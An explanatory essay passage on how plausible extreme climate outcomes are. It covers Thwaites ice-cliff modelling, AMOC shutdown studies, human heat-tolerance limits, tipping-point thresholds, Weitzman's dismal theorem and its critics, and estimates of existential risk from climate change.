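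Nobody has observed the mechanism, as the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration notes. Morlighem and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable*, tested it on Thwaites, a West Antarctic glacier that could raise the sea by more than 60 cm. They used three high-resolution models, whereas earlier tests had used a single low-resolution one, according to Dartmouth's *Study Finds Highest Prediction of Sea-Level Rise Unlikely*. In all three, the ice cliffs caused no further retreat of Thwaites this century. When the team forced the simulated glacier back into a deeper basin to expose a taller cliff, the ice sped up and thinned, which slowed the collapse and stabilised the cliff.

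This is good evidence against a rapid collapse of Thwaites before 2100, though it covers only one glacier. The researchers still expected Thwaites to "retreat unstably in the coming centuries" by other means, according to a statement about the study. ICCI's *Risk of Marine Ice Cliff Collapse Depends on Upstream Ice Thickness* describes an earlier modelling study, which found that sea ice and fallen debris can slow cliff collapse, while some patterns of ice flow speed it up.

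Some of the ice loss may no longer depend on the emissions scenario. Thwaites Glacier and its neighbour Pine Island began retreating in the mid-twentieth century, and in simulations by Williams, Trevers and colleagues (2026), Thwaites loses ice even without ocean melting.

Sea level rise of nearly 2 m by 2100 now looks very unlikely, because it would probably require both emissions like those in SSP5-8.5 and ice cliffs that collapse as DeConto and Pollard modelled.

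### Sea level after 2100

Sea level keeps rising for thousands of years after temperatures stabilise, because the deep ocean and the ice sheets take that long to adjust. The IPCC estimated the rise over the next 2,000 years for several levels of warming, with low confidence:

| Lasting warming | Rise over 2,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 2–3 m |
| 2°C | 2–6 m |
| 3°C | 4–10 m |
| 4°C | 12–16 m |
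| 5°C | 19–22 m |

The IPCC has high confidence that sea level rise will eventually exceed 1.01 m, the top of the likely range for SSP5-8.5 in 2100, in every scenario. A map of the coast in 2100 under RCP8.5, with a metre of sea level rise, therefore shows roughly what a cooler world will face later. The delay is valuable because a city with 200 years to build defences or move is much better off than one with 75. But a 3°C world would still lose a great deal of today's coastline.

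### How the Atlantic circulation works

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the seas around Greenland, the water loses heat to the air and becomes denser, and in winter it mixes deep into the ocean (deep convection). It then flows back south, mostly one to two kilometres down. Oceanographers measure the flow in sverdrups, or millions of cubic metres per second.

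The circulation partly sustains itself, because the salt it brings north helps make the water dense enough to sink. If the flow weakens, less salt arrives, the surface water becomes lighter, and the flow weakens further. Less mixing also lets rain and meltwater build up at the surface.

Global warming probably starts this process by heating the surface water. *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, 2026) reports that changes in heat over the regions of deep convection are at least ten times as large as changes in fresh water, even counting meltwater from Greenland. In the models, deep convection collapses within 20–30 years, and the deep circulation runs down over the following 50–100 years.

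### Shutdown after 2100

Most climate model runs stop in 2100. Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse*, collected the 20 runs that continue to 2300 or 2500. In every one where the Atlantic overturning fell below about 10 sverdrups by 2100 (it was 14–26 in the late twentieth century), the deep circulation later shut down. The researchers therefore assumed that any model without a longer run was also heading for a shutdown if its overturning was below that level in 2100.

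| Scenario | Shutdown in runs beyond 2100 | Estimated share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 9 of 9 models | 70% |
| SSP2-4.5 | 1 of 2 models, and only in 2 of its 14 runs | 37% |
| SSP1-2.6 | 2 of 9 models | 25% |

The last paragraph of the original paper gave different shares by mistake, which Drijfhout (2025), in *Corrigendum*, corrected to those above.

The 37% estimate matters most now because it is for SSP2-4.5, the closest of the three scenarios to current policies, but it has the least direct support. Only two models ran that scenario past 2100. In one, the circulation survived every time, and in the other it recovered in 12 of 14 runs. The rule of thumb could also miss some shutdowns, since in three models the circulation was still above 10 sverdrups in 2100 but shut down later.

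Even so, SSP5-8.5 contributes little to the overall risk in these models. With the illustrative weights used earlier for extreme warming, and with Medium treated as SSP2-4.5 and Low as SSP1-2.6, the average share of models is roughly 35%, of which SSP5-8.5 contributes less than one percentage point. If the models are about right, retiring SSP5-8.5 leaves most of the risk in place, though a share of models is not a probability for the real ocean.

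### Are the models right?

For years oceanographers suspected that climate models made the AMOC too stable. Drijfhout, who led the 2025 study, and Sanchez-Franks now ask whether the latest models make it too unstable. Some of these models warm too much in response to CO2 and react too strongly to cleaner air, and direct measurements of the AMOC since 2004 show no clear decline. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks leave the question open and list tests that could settle it. As the Potsdam Institute notes, the models also leave out the extra fresh water from ice loss in Greenland, which makes the AMOC look too stable.

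A study led by Jonathan Baker of the Met Office, the UK's weather service, conflicts less with Drijfhout's 2025 result than the headlines suggest. His team subjected 34 models to a sudden quadrupling of CO2 or a flood of fresh water. The circulation weakened by 20–81% over 90 years but never stopped completely, according to The Independent. Winds over the Southern Ocean keep pulling deep water to the surface, and Madge (2025), in *Climate change*, quotes Baker's explanation that some water must therefore keep sinking in the North Atlantic. Baker's runs cover 90 years, while Drijfhout's shutdowns mostly happen after 2100 and leave a weak, shallow flow that carries almost no heat to northern Europe.

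Estimates of how much the Atlantic current will weaken by 2100 also conflict, even when researchers use observations to choose between models. Caltech's *Atlantic Ocean Current Expected to Undergo Limited Weakening with Climate Change* gives 18–43%, even under the highest emissions. A 2026 study by Portmann and colleagues, described in climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026), estimated 51% (±8 points) under SSP2-4.5 and about 20% (±25 points) under SSP1-2.6. Several news outlets mistook the 51%, which is the expected loss of strength, for the chance of a collapse.

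A third group of researchers thinks the speed of warming matters more than its level. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised CO2 at different rates in one climate model. The Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) did not collapse at 5.5°C of warming when CO2 rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, but it collapsed at about 2°C when CO2 rose by 2.5 or 5 parts per million a year. The real concentration is rising by 2.6 parts per million a year. In the same model, the circulation recovered under RCP2.6 but collapsed from about 2110 under RCP4.5 and from about 2060 under RCP8.5.

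If the real ocean behaves this way, avoiding SSP5-8.5 only delays the danger by about 50 years. But the result comes from a single model, and the team had to add a large artificial flow of fresh water because the simulated circulation was otherwise too stable. With a smaller correction, the circulation also recovered under RCP4.5.

Cini, Jacques-Dumas and colleagues (2026) found a stronger dependence on emissions in *Comparing Rare-Event Algorithms and Direct Sampling*. In their simpler model, the chance of a collapse under SSP5-8.5 is below 1% by 2100, about 20% by 2150 and about 95% by 2200. The chance is much lower throughout under SSP2-4.5 and SSP4-6.0.

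At a workshop in June 2026, 61 experts broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken, but disagreed about whether realistic emissions could push it past a point where it keeps weakening by itself (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*).

After a shutdown, the region around the North Atlantic would cool sharply under low emissions, with spreading sea ice adding to the cooling, whereas under SSP5-8.5 greenhouse warming would outweigh the loss of ocean heat. BBC Science Focus' *The US coastline is heading for an ocean disaster* cites a study in which cold extremes after a collapse reach −20°C in London and −48°C in Oslo. Severe cold after a shutdown is therefore more of a danger to northern Europe under moderate emissions than under RCP8.5.

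### Heat the body can't survive

Sweat cools people only if it evaporates, and it evaporates slowly in humid air. The wet-bulb temperature, which accounts for both heat and humidity, is the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool a surface. At 40°C and 50% humidity, it is about 31°C.

In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued that nobody could survive a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C for more than about six hours, because skin, at about 35°C, could no longer lose heat. They estimated that some regions would start to pass this limit at about 7°C of global warming, and that at 11–12°C the places where most people now live would pass it too. By these estimates, heat could make regions uninhabitable only if the world kept burning fossil fuels for centuries.

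Later work has made the danger look much closer. Colin Raymond and colleagues found in 2020 that a few weather stations near the Persian Gulf and in the Indus valley had already recorded wet-bulb temperatures of 35°C for an hour or two. In 2022 Daniel Vecellio and colleagues at Penn State University tracked the core temperature of young, healthy volunteers doing light activity in a heated chamber. Their core temperature began to rise without levelling off at wet-bulb temperatures of about 30–31°C in humid air and 25–28°C in hot, dry air.

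Sherwood and Huber estimated the heat that would kill a resting person within hours, while the Penn State experiments found the point at which the body starts to lose control of its temperature. People can stop working, drink water or find somewhere cooler before the heat becomes fatal. A 2023 study led by Jennifer Vanos calculated six-hour survival limits directly and got wet-bulb temperatures of about 26–34°C for young adults and 22–34°C for older ones, depending on humidity and sun. So 35°C was too high even as a survival limit, especially in dry heat.

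Vecellio and Huber's team used the Penn State limits to estimate who would face such heat at each level of warming. At 2°C, it would affect about 2.2 billion people in and around the Indus valley, 1 billion in eastern China and 800 million in sub-Saharan Africa for many hours a year. At 3°C, it would spread to the eastern and central United States. At 4°C, Hodeidah in Yemen would have about 300 days of such heat a year. These figures include everyone living in the affected places, many of whom could stay indoors with a fan or air conditioning.

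Age also makes a large difference. A 2025 review led by Tom Matthews of King's College London estimated that at 2°C of warming, extreme heat could exceed what healthy adults under 60 can physically cope with on about 6% of the world's land. For older people, the figure is about 35% at 2°C and about 60% at 4–5°C. Heat that kills healthy young adults starts to appear only at 4–5°C, in the hottest subtropical regions.

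The reduced estimates of how much heat people can tolerate matter more here than the change of scenario. The highest wet-bulb temperatures in the tropics rise by roughly 1°C for each degree of warming. Moving from SSP5-8.5 to Medium lowers them by about 1.7°C in 2100, while the Penn State limit for humid air is 4–5°C below the old one. Billions of people would therefore face dangerous heat even without RCP8.5, starting at 2°C of warming, which both Medium and High reach by about 2050. But heat that would kill a healthy adult outdoors in the shade across large regions still requires warming of 4°C or more, so it has become much less likely this century.

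### Sorting the tipping points

In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence on tipping points and estimated the warming at which each part of the climate system would tip. The table lists their main estimates and, for each tipping point, the scenarios whose central warming reaches the best estimate by 2100.

| Element | Best estimate (range) | Time to play out | Reached by 2100 in |
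|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5°C (1.0–2.0) | about 10 years | Low and above |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | about 10,000 years | Low and above |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | about 2,000 years | Low and above |
| Deep convection south of Greenland | 1.8°C (1.1–3.8) | about 10 years | Low and above |
| Mountain glaciers | 2.0°C (1.5–3.0) | about 200 years | Medium and above |
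| Low-lying basins in East Antarctica | 3.0°C (2.0–6.0) | about 2,000 years | High and SSP5-8.5 |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2.0–6.0) | about 100 years | SSP5-8.5 only |
| AMOC | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | about 50 years | SSP5-8.5 only |
| Widespread permafrost collapse | 4.0°C (3.0–6.0) | about 50 years | SSP5-8.5 only |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3°C (4.5–8.7) | about 20 years | None |
| Rest of the East Antarctic ice sheet | 7.5°C (5.0–10.0) | over 10,000 years | None |

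Retiring SSP5-8.5 makes almost no difference to the first five, because they are at risk below 3°C, but it makes a large difference to the Amazon, the AMOC and permafrost. Warming passes 4°C in the 2080s under SSP5-8.5 and around 2130 under High, while the central estimate for Medium is still well below 4°C in 2150. Even under SSP5-8.5, warming would not have reached the thresholds for the last two this century unless the climate turned out to be unusually sensitive.

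The best estimates of these thresholds are a rough guide, because the ranges are wide and overlap. Warming of 2.9°C is within the range for both the Amazon and the AMOC, and studies of the AMOC since 2022 give little reason to assume it is safe below 4°C. Van Westen and colleagues doubt that a single warming threshold for the AMOC is meaningful. Crossing a threshold briefly may do less harm than staying above it, particularly for ice sheets, which respond slowly.

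Most revisions since 2022 have lowered the estimated warming thresholds for tipping points. The 2025 *Global Tipping Points Report* put the central estimate for coral reefs at 1.2°C, which the world has already passed, and the lower end of the range for the Amazon at 1.5°C if deforestation continues. For the Amazon, stopping deforestation could therefore matter as much as avoiding the highest emissions. In a 2025 review, Chris Stokes and colleagues argued that the ice sheets may become unstable at around 1°C.

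Some scientists worry that several tipping points could together cause warming like that in RCP8.5, even with moderate emissions. A paper in *One Earth*, described in Eos' *Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse*, argues that the risk of a long-term "hothouse" about 5°C above pre-industrial temperatures may be higher than people think. But known carbon-cycle feedbacks add only a few tenths of a degree this century, so a hothouse would take far longer to develop than the warming in SSP5-8.5.

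## Whether extreme warming threatens civilisation

Several metres of sea-level rise or a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation would be a disaster, but neither would necessarily end civilisation. For climate change to do that, the world would have to warm to an extreme level, societies would have to collapse because of it, and they would have to stay collapsed. As a formula:

P(lasting collapse) = P(extreme warming) × P(collapse at that warming) × P(no recovery after a collapse)

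The evidence on coal, solar power and climate policy affects only the probability of extreme warming. Its effect on the overall risk depends on how hot the world must get before societies collapse.

Under the illustrative weights used earlier, ruling out SSP5-8.5 would remove nearly all of the risk of collapse if only warming above 6°C could cause it, but would leave most of the risk if 4°C were enough. Those weights give a 0.08% chance of 6°C by 2100 and a 4.4% chance of 4°C. If societies could collapse only above 6°C, with a chance of one in ten, the risk of collapse would be 0.008%, and about nine-tenths of it would come from SSP5-8.5. If 4°C already brought a one-in-a-hundred chance of collapse, through failed harvests and wars, the risk would be 0.044%, and less than a fifth of it would come from SSP5-8.5.

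People also mean different things by collapse. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as state failure or political fragmentation with a fairly rapid and lasting loss of capital and identity. The paper reserves "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. Existential risk usually means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

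Politicians and activists use "existential" much more loosely. According to *The existential risk space of climate change* (Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues, 2022), the IPCC's 2022 report on impacts applies the word mainly to threats such as rising seas around small island states. A country can cease to exist at a level of warming that most of humanity would survive. None of the "key risks" in the IPCC's fifth assessment would threaten human civilisation as a whole.

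### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument for worrying about unlikely climate disasters is the dismal theorem, from Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Weitzman argued that the expected loss from climate change may have no upper limit. The theorem combines an assumption about the value of money with an argument about probability, and it doesn't depend on how a collapse would happen.

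Marginal utility is the value a person gets from one more unit of consumption. Economists often assume that it rises as people become poorer, according to the formula C^(−η), where C is consumption relative to today's and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people who have lost half their consumption, and 100 times as much to people who have lost 90% of it. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit.

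The argument about probability concerns the "tail" of a distribution, its most extreme outcomes. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, the probability of increasingly bad outcomes falls exponentially or faster, whereas in a fat-tailed distribution it falls more slowly. Weitzman argued that the tail must be fat if we have to estimate from limited evidence how widely outcomes vary. Suppose that growth in consumption over the next two centuries follows a bell curve of unknown width. A limited number of observations can't rule out a very wide curve, so a careful forecaster has to average over all the possible widths, which produces a curve with a fat tail. More evidence makes the tail thinner, but it stays fat with any finite amount of evidence.

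The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is the sum, over all outcomes, of marginal utility times probability. In Weitzman's model, marginal utility grows exponentially as outcomes get worse, while probability falls more slowly, so the products keep growing and the sum is infinite. Discounting the future doesn't change this, because multiplying an infinite sum by a fixed discount factor still gives infinity.

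Taken literally, this means society should spend almost all its income on preventing warming. Weitzman instead proposed capping the loss at the value people place on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a finite value on preventing a death. The cap would presumably be very large, so the result of a cost-benefit analysis would depend heavily on its size and on the probability of the worst outcomes.

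Weitzman also tried to estimate the probability of extreme warming. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2, equals 1.2°C ÷ (1 − g), where 1.2°C is the warming without feedbacks and g is the strength of the feedbacks. He used 22 studies to put a 5% chance on climate sensitivity exceeding 7°C, which corresponds to a g of 0.83. He then added 0.067 to g for the CO2 and methane that a warmer planet would release, which raised the 7°C to 11.5°C. He rounded this to a 5% chance that a doubling of CO2 would eventually cause at least 10°C of warming, and the same method gave a 1% chance of at least 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain".

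These estimates now look much too high. With the IPCC's 2021 estimate of 5°C for the 95th percentile of climate sensitivity, the same method gives 6.9°C instead of 11.5°C. The lower figure doesn't depend on whether SSP5-8.5 is plausible, because the calculation assumes a single doubling of greenhouse gas concentrations, which the world will probably pass even under current policies.

### Is the loss really unlimited?

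The economist Robert Pindyck accepted that the tail might be fat but rejected infinite marginal utility. Zero consumption usually means death, and the value of avoiding death is very large but finite.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) used a simple model in which T degrees of warming cuts consumption to 1 ÷ (1 + T) of its level without warming, a 91% loss at 10°C. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C was 0.7% with the thin tail and 4.1% with the fat one.

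If η is 2 and marginal utility has no cap, the expected marginal utility is 13 with the thin tail, meaning that an extra unit of consumption is worth 13 times as much as it would be without warming. With the fat tail, it is infinite. The table shows the values Pindyck's formulas give if marginal utility stops rising above a certain temperature.

| Marginal utility stops rising at | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
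|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

With a cap at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the higher value because it makes moderately high warming more likely. With a cap at 10°C, the two are almost equal. So fat tails don't automatically make extreme outcomes decisive. But the result depends on the cap, and Pindyck has no better way of choosing one than Weitzman did. He allows that the cap could be a large multiple of the value of a life, since a disaster that bad might also prevent future generations from existing.

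William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, had already argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) illustrates the problem with infinite marginal utility using the example of an asteroid that could be deflected for $10 trillion. Under the standard formula, the world should pay this however small the chance of a collision. No society behaves this way, and it's hard to see why one should.

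Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail may not be enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. If consumption disasters follow a power law with exponent k, expected marginal utility is infinite only if η is at least k + 1. To estimate k, he examined ten-year declines in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases. The exponent was about 4.2 for all the disasters and about 2.4 for the very worst, with a large margin of error. He concluded that η would have to be around 4 or more, which is higher than economists usually find.

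The worst disasters matter most here, and with an exponent of 2.4 the threshold for η is only 3.4. Pindyck regards values of 2 and 3 as well within the usual range, so the margin isn't large. The data also come from single countries, which could trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it, whereas a worldwide collapse would leave no outside countries to help.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that Nordhaus's own climate model used the utility formula he was now criticising. He argued that if changing the formula for extreme poverty could alter the conclusions so much, the conclusions of the standard models were fragile too. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011), he calculated that Nordhaus's damage function gives a loss of only 19% of output at 10°C. Under that function, if warming reached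 10°C after two centuries of 2% annual growth, people would be 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times, as if growth had been 1.9% a year. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had never meant the function for such temperatures, but nobody has a well-founded replacement.

Millner (2013), in *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, grouped the criticisms of the theorem into claims that it is irrelevant to cost-benefit analysis, that the tails may not be fat, and that the utility function is unsuitable. He considered the last of these the most serious. A broader family of utility functions gives finite answers even with fat tails, but choosing one depends on how bad we think the end of a society would be, which mathematics can't settle.

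The theorem is a good reason to distrust any cost-benefit analysis that ignores extreme outcomes. It provides no evidence that societies would collapse at a particular temperature, because it contains nothing about crops, governments or wars.

### What a lower emissions ceiling changes

Lower emissions make extreme warming much less likely, even if the tail is fat. Weitzman's 2011 article gives the chance of different levels of eventual warming if greenhouse gas concentrations, measured as equivalent CO2, stay constant. These are his figures for a fat-tailed distribution:

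| Concentration (parts per million) | Median eventual warming | Chance of at least 5°C | Chance of at least 10°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5°C | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| 700 | 4.0°C | 25% | 3.2% |
| 900 | 5.1°C | 52% | 6.6% |

The forcing in RCP8.5 is equivalent to about 1,270 parts per million of CO2, and extending Weitzman's formula to that level gives roughly a 14% chance of at least 10°C of warming. The median forcing for 2100 in the ensemble run by Sarofim and colleagues is equivalent to about 700 parts per million, which gives a 3.2% chance, more than three-quarters lower. Both estimates are probably too high, because Weitzman assumed a 15% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, compared with about 10% on the IPCC's 2021 figures.

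If the expected loss is infinite, though, this reduction makes no difference, because the loss is infinite at both 1,270 and 500 parts per million as long as the tail is fat. Without a cap, the theorem therefore can't distinguish a successful climate policy from a useless one. With any finite cap, reducing the chance of the worst outcomes by three-quarters also reduces their contribution to the expected loss by about three-quarters. The lower emissions outlook matters a great deal in this more sensible version, but the remaining risk may still be worth paying to avoid.

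Gerard Roe and Yoram Bauman (2013), in *Climate sensitivity*, emphasise that a very sensitive climate warms slowly. The most extreme temperatures would arrive centuries from now, so people would have time to move, adapt or remove CO2 from the air. Weitzman worried that the same delay would keep people from recognising the danger until it was too late to prevent it.

### How likely is an existential catastrophe?

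Philosophers and researchers who study threats to humanity have tried to estimate the risk by looking at how climate change could cause an existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of climate change causing such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, the same as his estimate for nuclear war. He considered his estimates accurate only to within about a factor of three.

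Ord looked for ways that heat could directly end civilisation and found none at any realistic level of warming. Even after 20°C of warming, he argued, some coastal and high-altitude areas would stay cool enough for people. The exceptions were "runaway" and "moist" greenhouse effects, in which water vapour traps so much heat that the oceans start to evaporate or escape to space. He thought burning fossil fuels was very unlikely to trigger either, but couldn't rule it out. Most of his 1 in 1,000 estimate therefore reflects doubt about whether the science is complete.

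Ord's estimate is hard to reconcile with the odds of extreme warming this century. The chance of passing 6°C by 2100 is about 1 in 1,000, so warming above 6°C would account for his whole estimate only if it were certain to cause a permanent collapse. Either the estimate is too high or most of the risk comes from somewhere else, such as wars at lower levels of warming, warming after 2100 or something nobody has thought of.

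William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, reached a similar view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He found it hard to see how even 7–10°C of warming could directly cause civilisation to collapse. Heat would devastate farming and outdoor work in the tropics, but richer countries could adapt, temperate regions would suffer less, and frozen land further north would become usable.

In a 2022 report published on the website of MacAskill's book, Halstead estimated a much lower risk than Ord did. He built several models of direct extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. A runaway greenhouse effect would need a CO2 concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million, and he thinks there isn't enough recoverable fossil fuel to reach it.

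Halstead takes one mechanism at lower concentrations more seriously, the breakup of the low clouds that shade the subtropical oceans. In some models, these clouds break up above about 1,200 parts per million of CO2 and the planet warms by a further 8°C within years or decades. Halstead thinks hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die if this happened. Retiring SSP5-8.5 makes a large difference here, since that scenario reaches more than 1,100 parts per million by 2100. If a little over half of the emitted CO2 stays in the air, the High scenario reaches only about 700 in 2100 and 900 in 2150.

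Halstead estimated the risk from indirect effects, mainly war between major powers, at about 1 in 100,000, and struggled to get the figure above 1 in 1,000. He described this as a best guess in a field with almost no literature, and warned that models like his can create false precision.

The warning is important because a very small estimate requires great confidence in the method behind it. If there is a 1% chance that Halstead's analysis has missed an important mechanism, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 in that case, this possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000, as much as his whole estimate of the indirect risk. A reasonable person could therefore defend a figure several times higher without disputing his evidence. But the same argument justifies a figure of 1 in 100 only for someone who thinks a missed mechanism is both likely and very dangerous.

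There is also little earlier work to compare these numbers with. According to *Reply to Kelman* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), systematic academic study of human extinction began only in the 1990s.

### Climate Endgame and its critics

Kemp's *Climate Endgame* proposed a research programme on the worst outcomes of climate change. Its main argument is that these outcomes don't require extreme temperatures, because one failure can cause others, as when a cyclone destroys the power supply just before a deadly heatwave. A poor harvest could lead governments to ban food exports, which would raise prices elsewhere, and hungry people might then overthrow a weak government or fight over land.

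Something like the first half of this sequence happened with rice in 2007–2008. India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted sales, and the world price roughly tripled, although there was no serious shortage. The crisis caused riots and hardship in several countries, but governments lifted the restrictions and prices fell within months. The episode shows that political reactions can turn a small shock into a large one, and that such a crisis can end without spreading further.

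Climate Endgame also warns about extreme heat in places that are already unstable. It projects that by about 2070, around 2 billion people will live where the average annual temperature is above 29°C, compared with about 30 million now. Many of these places are in countries with weak governments, and some are in or near countries with nuclear weapons. The projection assumes SSP3-7.0 emissions and SSP3's large population.

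In the projection, global warming reaches 2.8°C by about 2070. The High scenario reaches that level around 2080 and the Medium scenario in the 2090s, so the heat arrives 10 to 25 years later. The number of people exposed also depends on population growth and on how many people move away. An annual average of 29°C doesn't make a place uninhabitable, since millions of people already live in cities that hot, such as Khartoum.

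In October 2022, three critics of high-emissions scenarios, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, replied in the same journal with *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that researchers should study catastrophic outcomes, but thought climate science already gave them too much attention. RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 made up roughly half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on impacts. The three also considered SSP3-7.0, which Kemp's team had used, implausible, and suggested SSP2-4.5 as a more plausible high-end scenario.

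For the 2.1–3.5°C of warming in SSP2-4.5, they cited projected losses of about 2–15% of world GDP in 2100. Even in SSP3, the storyline with the slowest economic growth, income per person more than doubles in most countries. They also argued that exaggerating disaster is dangerous. Fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, based on forecasts that proved wrong, contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. In an international survey of young people, 45% said thoughts about climate change were affecting their daily lives.

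In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) accepted that emissions like those in SSP3-7.0 or SSP5-8.5 "appear unlikely", but argued that stronger feedbacks or a longer period of emissions could produce the same temperatures. They also argued that their critics confused high warming with catastrophe, which depends as well on how severe the impacts are, how fragile societies are and how people respond.

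They illustrated this by supposing that five layers of risk (emissions, the climate's response, impacts, social fragility and human responses) each have a 99% chance of a non-catastrophic outcome. The chance that at least one goes wrong is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

The calculation works only if a failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe, but high emissions harm people only through the climate's response and its impacts. If all five layers had to fail, and did so independently, the chance would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The true chance must be somewhere between that and 5%, because the layers affect each other and a severe failure in one can cause a catastrophe even if the failure in another is mild. The 5% therefore illustrates how risks can add up and shouldn't be quoted as an estimate.

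Burgess and his co-authors were right about emissions and about the danger of presenting an implausible scenario as the likely future. Their choice of SSP2-4.5 as the high end has held up less well, since the 2026 High scenario is well above it. Kemp's team was too quick to accept evidence for very high emissions. They relied on the comparison by Schwalm and his colleagues, and they misread Christensen's estimate of a 35% chance of exceeding RCP8.5 to mean that the scenario was "35% more likely".

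The exchange settled little about the risk of collapse. Projections in which income doubles by 2100 don't show that a collapse is unlikely, because the models behind them don't include wars or failing states. Kemp's team called for research into how likely a cascade is at 2°C, 3°C or 4°C, but offered no estimate.

### Harvests

Famine is the most obvious way warming could cause a collapse, and it is easier to study than war. Climate Endgame cites a study that estimated the chance, in any given year, of the top four maize-exporting countries all losing more than 10% of their harvest at once. The estimate was 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C.

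This is a serious threat to food prices and to countries that depend on imports, but it is much less than a global famine. The United States turns more than a third of its maize into fuel, and much of the rest of the world's maize feeds animals, so people could eat more maize directly in an emergency. The study also leaves out most of the ways farmers would adapt over several decades, such as planting new varieties or moving production north.

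Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues compared crop models in 2021 and found that under SSP5-8.5 maize yields would fall by 24% by the end of the century, while wheat yields would rise by 18%. Much of the gain in wheat comes from the extra CO2, which helps it grow. If the planet warmed by 4°C under moderate emissions because the climate was unusually sensitive, there would be less CO2 in the air, and wheat would do worse than SSP5-8.5 runs suggest.

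Halstead relies on projections in which average food consumption per person rises above today's level, even at 4°C of warming, because farming keeps improving. These projections are good evidence against a permanent global food shortage caused by gradual warming. Because they are averages, they can't show whether several harvests would fail in the same year, or whether exporters would then keep selling to poor countries. Progress in farming also depends on stable governments and trade, which a collapse would disrupt.

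### Conflict and migration

Most research on climate and conflict is about civil wars, partly because wars between countries have become rare. Halstead reports that researchers broadly agree that climate has so far mattered much less than poverty and weak governments, but disagree strongly about its future effect. In a 2019 study led by Katharine Mach, a group of experts put the chance of a substantial increase in conflict risk at 13% for 2°C of warming and 26% for 4°C.

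A civil war is much less severe than the collapse of civilisation, and many studies include any conflict that kills more than 25 people. The greater danger is a war between countries with nuclear weapons. Halstead thinks climate change could plausibly contribute to a conflict between India and Pakistan or India and China, but is unlikely to be an important cause of one between the United States and Russia or China. In the route he finds most plausible, failed harvests cause civil conflict, which then draws in other countries.

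Data on past conflicts can't give a probability of nuclear war at 4°C of warming. The studies use droughts and hot years in a world that has warmed by little more than 1°C, and no two major nuclear powers have ever fought a full-scale war. Researchers can show that a hot year slightly raises the chance of violence in a poor farming region, but extending that result to nuclear war is guesswork.

The effects of migration, which is often listed as a separate cause of collapse, depend on how governments respond. In 2021 the World Bank estimated that climate change could make as many as 216 million people move within their own countries by 2050. Moving can reduce the harm, but it becomes more dangerous if borders close, cities can't cope or politicians stir up hatred of newcomers. These reactions are more likely in a divided world like the one in the High scenario, so its storyline is worth studying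 along with its temperatures.

### Past societies and past climates

Archaeologists have linked droughts and other regional changes in climate to the decline or transformation of many past societies. These cases show that climate can contribute to a collapse, sometimes even when the change is fairly small. But researchers who start with a collapse and then look for a drought will often find one, and they will miss the societies that survived equally bad droughts. Measuring how dangerous droughts were requires counting those societies too. Climate Endgame advises caution about lessons from premodern societies, because they differed so much from modern ones in population, inequality and government.

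It is also unclear whether modern societies are safer than past ones. They have fertiliser and weather forecasts, and worldwide trade lets a country import food after a bad harvest. But trade and finance can also spread a crisis caused by drought to countries that had no drought. We cannot tell from past societies which effect would be stronger at 4°C of warming.

Geological history is better evidence on extinction. According to Halstead, the planet has several times been as much as 17°C warmer than today without runaway feedbacks that killed all life. Warm periods and rapid warming were associated with ecological disaster before the Cretaceous period began 145 million years ago, but they haven't been since. He explores the theory that the ecology and geography of the earlier period explain the change.

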